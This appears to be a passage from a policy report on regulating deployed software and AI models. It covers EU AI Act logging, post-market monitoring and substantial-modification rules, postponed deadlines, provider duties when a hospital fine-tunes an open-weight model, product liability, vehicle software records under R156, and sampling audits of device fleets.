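*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies shared information about vulnerabilities mainly by choice before September 2026. While the EU was still negotiating the Act, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that collecting reports of unrepaired vulnerabilities would create an attractive target for spies and criminals. The final law lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries, under conditions the European Commission adopted in December 2025. A delay limits how many people learn of a flaw early, but the first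 team and usually ENISA still receive the information. It is too early to tell whether the reporting duty leads to faster repairs.

### The AI Act: logs, monitoring and substantial changes

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. These requirements mostly don't apply to cars, because the EU regulates them through vehicle law.

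A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider (the company responsible for the system) and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act doesn't require every log entry to include the model's hash, so a provider could comply with a log that shows when a system gave an answer but not the exact weights that produced it. Adding the hash would take little space and would let an investigator identify those weights.

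Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. If the data stays on a hospital's server, the provider has to arrange for the hospital to share results, or find another way to measure performance. The hospital must watch for problems and tell the provider about serious incidents. Providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, and less time for deaths and some widespread harms. Most incidents involving medical devices fall under separate reporting rules.

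Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan it in the original assessment. Providers can therefore describe future changes in advance, particularly for systems that keep learning after sale, much as they can under an FDA predetermined change control plan.

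Compressing a model is not automatically a substantial modification. A 4-bit copy that the provider planned for and tested would normally be acceptable. A provider who had not planned for one would need evidence that it still met the requirements. Given Kaya's results on refusals, a general quality score would not be enough.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The original general date was 2 August 2026. The law that postponed these duties came into force on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause on AI regulation. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not prepare properly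 while the technical standards were late. Consumer and digital-rights groups objected that people would wait longer for protection.

Article 111 of the Act exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates from the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new law clarifies that the exemption applies if at least one unit of the same type and model was on the market in time. If the scanner company sells its first scanner in Europe in July 2028, it could go on selling identical ones in 2030 without meeting the requirements. This spares the company from having two sets of rules for one fleet, but it also gives the company a reason to put off redesigning an old product.

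### When a customer modifies an open-weight model

Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight chat model, trains it further on its own records and uses it to decide which emergency patients to see first. The AI Act classifies emergency triage as high-risk. Because the hospital has turned a general model into a high-risk system, it becomes the provider and takes on the duties of testing, logging and monitoring. Publishing the weights does not by itself make the original developer responsible for the hospital's system.

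The developer keeps its own duties for the original model, including a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, even if the weights are free. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that the hospital also becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took $3 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, the hospital would have to use more than $10^{24}$. An ordinary fine-tuning job takes far less, and quantisation takes even less than that. The hospital would therefore normally be responsible for the triage system but not for the underlying model.

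That may leave the hospital with duties it cannot easily meet, because it doesn't know how the developer chose and checked the training data. The Act requires the original provider of an AI system to cooperate when somebody else turns it into a high-risk one, unless the provider has clearly ruled this out. A hospital should therefore check the model's terms and documentation before it starts, and choose another model if they are inadequate.

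The other regimes also tend to place responsibility on whoever makes the change. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. A company that builds a free open-weight model into a product it sells must check that the model does not compromise the product's security. In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device's performance or purpose generally takes on a manufacturer's duties.

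A separate EU directive, recently revised, covers liability for harm. For products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product and can make a company that substantially modifies software liable for resulting defects. Free software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity is exempt, so a patient injured by a product built around a volunteer's published model weights may have a claim against the company that built the product but not against the volunteer.

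### What a manufacturer must know about each unit

| Regime | Version and configuration | Behaviour | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| R156 | Last known configuration of each vehicle due for an update | Tests before release | Covered by other vehicle rules |
| FDA change plan | Version and the devices each change covers | Tests in the plan, and any monitoring it promises | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, under separate FDA rules |
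| Cyber Resilience Act | List of the product's software components, but no register of what each unit runs | Security only | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and event logs | Performance throughout the system's life | Serious incidents |

R156 comes closest to requiring a record of each unit, but the record only has to be as recent as the car's last contact with the manufacturer. The scanner company could meet a similar rule even if it had not heard from 10,000 of its scanners, as long as it had recorded what each one was running when it last connected. The FDA and the EU can demand to see how a company manages updates, but none of these rules requires remote attestation of every device.

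A certificate for an update system therefore shows that the manufacturer had suitable procedures when the authority checked, but it is weak evidence of what software a particular car is running today. Reading the RXSWIN at the diagnostic port gives better evidence, although it still depends on the car's software to identify itself correctly. R156 requires manufacturers to protect the RXSWIN against tampering but lets them choose how.

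Manufacturers can reasonably object that continuous reports from every device would be costly and would intrude on owners' privacy. An authority could instead inspect a random sample. If all 300 scanners in a sample contain the files listed in the company's records, the authority can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the fleet differ from those records. The sample has to include scanners that have stopped connecting, since those are the most likely to differ.

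Installed software is easier to check in cars than in pharmacy scanners, because many countries already require regular car inspections and the scanners have no equivalent. R156 provides for inspectors to get the manufacturer's register of software versions, so a technician could compare the car's software with the register during the same visit as the brake test.
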